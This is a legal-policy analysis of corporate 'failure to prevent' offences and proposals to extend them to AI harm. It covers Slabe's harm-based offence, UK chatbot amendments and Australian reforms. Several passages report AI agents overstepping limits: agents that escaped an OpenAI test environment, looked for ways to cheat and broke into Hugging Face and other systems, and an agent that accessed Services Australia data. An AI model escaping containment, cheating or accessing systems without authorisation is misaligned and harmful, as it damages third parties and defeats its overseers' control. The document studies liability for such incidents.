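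The most direct evidence on company behaviour comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank. For *Corporate Criminal Liability*, Kathryn Westmore interviewed lawyers, academics and practitioners who had helped organisations respond to the tax offences when they came into force in 2017. There had been no prosecutions when Westmore wrote, and interviewees described the offences as something of an anticlimax and repeatedly called for more resources for prosecutors. RUSI's *Are we really making headway in holding corporate villains to account?* (2023) reports that interest within companies had dwindled, risk assessments had become outdated, and few companies considered the offences when designing new products.

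Interviews like these can reveal how compliance works in practice, which published policies would not. But they cannot show how common the problem is, and people who advise on compliance may have an interest in stricter enforcement. The study covers tax rather than bribery, for which companies had seen Rolls-Royce and Airbus pay hundreds of millions. It does not measure tax evasion, so it cannot show whether the offences deterred any.

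Even so, the study weakens the argument that prosecutions do not matter because deterrence is the aim. Companies seem to have paid attention when the tax offences were new and lost interest when nobody was charged. If that is typical, deterrence depends on at least occasional prosecutions. Westmore accepts that changing corporate culture may matter more than the number of convictions, but argues that the public will still judge the offences by their enforcement record.

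A settlement can also have benefits besides deterrence. Hilliard thought rewarding companies for reporting themselves helps uncover crimes that might otherwise have stayed secret. Ultra is only a partial example. It reported the Algerian conduct in 2018, after an agent's business partner had threatened legal action and around the time Algerian media began reporting corruption allegations. It did not tell the SFO about Oman until 2022.

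### Controls for a company's own use of AI

No court has yet considered what procedures are reasonable for a company whose staff use AI to write to customers or investors, so for now companies have to rely on their lawyers. WilmerHale's advice, for example, applies the familiar principles to the risk that employees will approve false statements that an AI system has drafted.

The company first needs an inventory of where it uses AI, especially for investor announcements, regulatory filings and claims to customers. A risk assessment that leaves out a tool the sales team uses every day would be hard to defend. For the riskier uses, WilmerHale recommends making a named senior manager accountable and training the people who approve the output.

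It also recommends that a person check every external statement before release, both for how it reads and against the underlying sources. In WilmerHale's example of the unsigned contract, a reviewer who asked to see the contract would have found the problem at once. The reviewer should be someone other than the finance director, who already knew. Such checks suit a half-yearly announcement, but they would be much harder for a system that sends thousands of messages a day, where a company would probably have to rely on testing and checking samples.

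The company should keep the prompts, drafts, significant edits and approvals so that it can later show how it produced a statement. It should keep these records even though prosecutors could use them, because it has to prove its own defence and will struggle to do so without evidence that anyone followed the procedures.

Testing should continue after the company starts using a system. WilmerHale suggests testing realistic failure scenarios and reviewing the system again whenever the model or its use changes significantly. For example, a company might ask its drafting tool for a positive update on a project that is going badly, then check whether the draft contains false good news and whether the reviewer notices. If an outside vendor supplies the tool, the contract should let the company learn about the system's limitations and audit its output.

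Companies can also use AI to prevent fraud. The Fraud Advisory Panel notes that the Home Office suggests technology such as data analytics and AI under four of the six principles. As these tools become cheaper and better, courts may come to expect large companies to use them, for example to flag suspicious payments that human auditors would miss.

WilmerHale advises companies to treat AI errors as a separate category of incident, set clear rules on whom to tell, and involve lawyers early. Quickly correcting a false statement will not prevent an investigation, but it may affect how seriously investigators view the failure.

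## Proposals for a failure-to-prevent offence covering AI harm

An AI system cannot commit the bribery, fraud or tax offence that the existing Acts require, so a failure-to-prevent offence for AI needs a different trigger. The proposals made in 2026 mostly use harm as the trigger.

### An offence triggered by harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Darryl Slabe, 2026) proposes a harm-based offence modelled on section 199. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences while a policy adviser in Australia.

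The article appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press and addresses the US Congress, though Slabe thinks the offence would fit more easily into UK law.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. They would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use as well as public release. The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

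Section 199 exempts smaller organisations, but this offence has no size threshold, so it would cover a start-up whose model caused enough harm. Slabe gives no figure for the harm threshold and no scale of fines, but does specify other penalties. A court could order a company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, or put it on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision.

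A simpler reform would be to treat the AI system as if it were an employee. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has argued that where a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's own. In the United States, the existing rules on vicarious liability would then apply. Slabe objects that the firm's precautions would not affect its guilt under this approach. Courts would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which might be hard to prove. If the offence were triggered by harm instead, prosecutors would not have to show that a machine's behaviour fitted the definition of a crime written for people.

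Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, under which a company would be guilty however careful it had been. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses, and might deter useful work. The proposed offence is essentially one of negligence, except that the company has to prove it was careful.

### Chatbots, online harms and Australia

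The House of Lords voted for a narrower offence on 18 March 2026, when it approved amendments on unsafe chatbots to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the amendments would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, the offence would cover content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For under-18s, it would also cover pornography, bullying and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Companies would have to assess the risks and address those they could identify before releasing a chatbot in the UK. Offenders could face up to five years in prison.

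The law firm RPC expected ministers to oppose the amendments in the Commons because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services. Ofcom already regulates services under that Act and can set expectations before anyone is hurt. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April, but RPC's article, published six weeks later, still describes the chatbot offence as a proposal awaiting the Commons, so it is not evidence that the final Act includes the offence.

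In *Failure to prevent online harms?* (2026), Natalie Turney proposes both criminal and civil failure-to-prevent models for online harms, including those with offline effects. She criticises lawmakers for reacting to each new technology after the fact, which leaves victims without justice. The proposal is not specific to AI. The civil model matters because civil cases do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

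Australia's government is considering an offence much closer to Slabe's. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into data held by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and into three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review, including one that officials explore an offence for cases where a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

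Accepting that recommendation commits the government only to studying the offence. The wording also doesn't specify who would bear the burden of proof. Under Slabe's offence, the company must prove that it took precautions, whereas Australian prosecutors might have to prove that the company did not. Dynamic Business's *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has legislated for liability on these terms.

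### The Law Commission's tests

The Law Commission's 2022 options paper set out principles for any new failure-to-prevent offence. The offence should require that someone completed a crime intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation should have a defence if it proves that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none, and the government should publish guidance. The Commission rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime because companies would have had to check their whole business for an enormous variety of offences.

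Slabe's proposed offence keeps the procedures defence but requires neither an underlying crime nor an intent to benefit the company. Dropping the benefit requirement is the smaller problem. The Law Commission was willing to do so for the neglect of people in care, since care workers rarely neglect anyone to benefit their employer, even though a provider's cost-cutting can make neglect more likely. Similarly, an AI developer does not want its model to injure anyone, but it saves money by cutting short the tests that might have revealed the danger.

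The lack of an underlying crime is harder to excuse, because the Law Commission relied partly on that crime to justify making the company prove its defence. Prosecutors would first have to prove the underlying offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that proof would itself suggest that the company's procedures had failed. Proof of harm is weaker evidence of such a failure, because a medical AI system could harm a patient even if everyone who built and tested it had done their job well. The Commission also reasoned that the company knows most about its own procedures and that an organisation cannot go to prison, and both reasons still apply to Slabe's offence. The Lords amendments allowed for prison sentences, which would make putting the burden of proof on an individual defendant harder to justify.

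An offence of failing to prevent "harm" could also be as broad as the general offence that the Commission rejected. With a short statutory list of harms, such as death, serious injury and major disruption of computer systems, companies would know what they had to prevent.

One of the Commission's options, an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, came close to the problem of AI agents. The Commission reasoned that employees might hack for their employer's advantage and that employers could reasonably use technical restrictions to stop them. It thought the government should consider the offence as part of a wider review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. White & Case's *One Step Closer To The Future (Part III)* points out that the Commission did not settle whether the offence would cover only employees or all associated persons.

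### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and reached the open internet. Looking for a way to cheat, they broke into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slabe cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

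Section 199 would not apply, because it covers fraud rather than hacking. Even if Parliament had created the computer misuse offence on the same structure, and the case had a sufficient link to the UK, prosecutors would need an employee or other associated person who knew that the agents were going to break into Hugging Face and meant them to. This is because the basic hacking offence requires a person to seek access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Engineers who set up a test in a closed environment presumably intend the agents to stay there. An employee who saw the agents escape and let them continue, hoping for useful results, might be guilty, but Slabe describes nobody like that. Without such a person, the case would fail before the court considered OpenAI's precautions.

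Under the harm-based offence, prosecutors could easily show that OpenAI had developed and deployed the agents, since internal use counts as deployment. But Slabe accepts that the damage was contained, so a harm threshold high enough to exclude trivial cases might also exclude the incident that inspired the proposal.

If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions. A developer may need to reduce safeguards to test what a model can do without them, so doing this is not necessarily careless, but it makes containment more important. The court would want to know how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, whether anyone was monitoring their messages, and how quickly staff could have shut them down.

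### A crime without a criminal

On Horder's account, the company should have stopped another person's crime. A harm-based offence requires no such crime, so a company could be convicted of failing to prevent what everyone would regard as an accident.

The best reply is that the company would be punished for its own carelessness, as firms already are under health and safety law. That is a good reason to allow punishment, but it also suggests that "failure to prevent" is the wrong model. A health and safety offence does not depend on anyone being hurt, whereas a developer with terrible containment would escape Slabe's offence if its agents happened to do little damage. The offence would not punish near misses, even though Slabe asks how many of them people will tolerate.

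In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes Avinash Singh, an Australian lawyer who doubts whether criminal law is equipped to deal with AI behaviour that may be unpredictable. The procedures defence partly addresses this concern, since it is not reasonable to expect precautions against a danger that nobody could have foreseen. However, the company would have to prove that the danger was unforeseeable, which would be hard to do for an escape similar to the widely reported incident at Hugging Face.

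### Developer or deployer?

Suppose a bank builds a sales assistant on a model it licenses from a developer, and the assistant misleads customers. The fault may lie in the model, in the bank's instructions or in the way the two interact, and each firm can blame the other. Slabe's two elements require the AI system to have caused the harm, but the article later refers to harm that the system caused or "materially contributed to". The looser test would suit shared responsibility better, because a court could judge each firm on its own precautions. The developer might show that it had tested the model and disclosed its limitations, and the bank might show that it had checked samples of the assistant's messages.

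But Slabe's offence applies only to a company that developed *and* deployed the system. The bank would not be covered unless building the assistant counts as development. The Australian wording also refers only to the company responsible for developing the model. This fits the leading AI developers but leaves much of the existing gap open. In the Law Commission's scenario of an AI system that lies to investors, a company that had bought the system could still escape liability, even if it never checked any of the system's messages. Changing "and" to "or" would solve this, but would extend the offence to almost every business that uses AI.

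Users' involvement complicates causation further. RPC reports that Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI could be criminally liable for information its chatbot gave to a gunman who attacked Florida State University. The gunman is a human criminal, but a customer is not an associated person of the company, so the existing UK model would not apply. Slabe's defence refers to harm that a system assisted or encouraged, which suggests that the new offence is meant to cover such cases. If so, the offence itself should expressly cover them.

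### What precautions are reasonable?

Official guidance could address the apparent unfairness of convicting a company for falling below an unwritten standard. Parliament relied on such guidance when it did something similar with bribery. The Law Commission also wanted ministers to be able to issue sector-specific guidance and approve guidance written by others, which would let them draw on technical experts. Australia's planned rules could provide another benchmark. Bot Mutiny lists possible duties to maintain security controls during development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and publish safety frameworks.

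Developers' existing safety frameworks are a less reliable guide. A company that broke its published commitments would struggle to prove that it had been careful, but if keeping them were enough, companies would have a reason to promise little. Common practice is also an unreliable standard. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its evaluations and found three intrusions it had not noticed, from test environments it had mistakenly left unsealed. Meta disclosed something similar. Even if a company was no worse than its competitors, a court might conclude that they had all been careless.

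Companies hold most of the evidence, which is a good argument for making them prove the defence. Even with that rule, prosecutors must first learn that something happened and prove that the company's system caused it. The Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the June intrusion. Reporting duties and powers to obtain records would therefore matter as much as the burden of proof.

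Even with those records, outsiders would find it hard to judge a developer's precautions. Slabe cites METR on how complex and expensive it would be to investigate whether an AI system's conduct forms a harmful pattern. A harm-based offence would not require proof of such a pattern, but a jury would still need confidential evidence about the company's safeguards and experts to explain it.

### Civil claims and corporate intent

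Civil law avoids some of these difficulties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement relies on existing law, under which a victim who sues in negligence must show that the company was careless but does not need to prove a guilty mind or meet the criminal standard of proof. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil would go further and make developers of the most advanced AI pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, so courts would not have to decide what precautions were reasonable.

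The weakness of private claims is that victims may not bring them. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Public authorities can fill some of this gap. Slabe mentions that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in August 2026, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. Ed Santow, an Australian law professor quoted by Dynamic Business, expects civil penalties to be more useful than a new crime, with criminal charges kept for reckless disregard of safety.

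According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that fines cannot work because AI companies are too rich, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. This is also an argument against relying on a failure-to-prevent offence, which punishes the organisation and not its directors. Slabe's proposed orders to withdraw a model or accept supervision might have more effect on a wealthy developer than a fine.

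The legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality" would keep the ordinary offences instead. It holds that a company's systems of conduct reveal its intentions, so a court need not find an individual with a guilty mind. The Law Commission explains that Australian federal law already allows courts to attribute intent to a company based on a culture that its policies and procedures reveal. Bant's theory would work best where a company kept using a sales system after learning that the system succeeded by lying. It would be much less convincing in the Hugging Face case, where the test environment was meant to contain the agents.

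Horder's principle of fair labelling counts against extending the theory that far. If a board carelessly allows an AI system to deceive investors, its wrong is a failure of supervision, and convicting the company of intentional fraud would misdescribe that failure.
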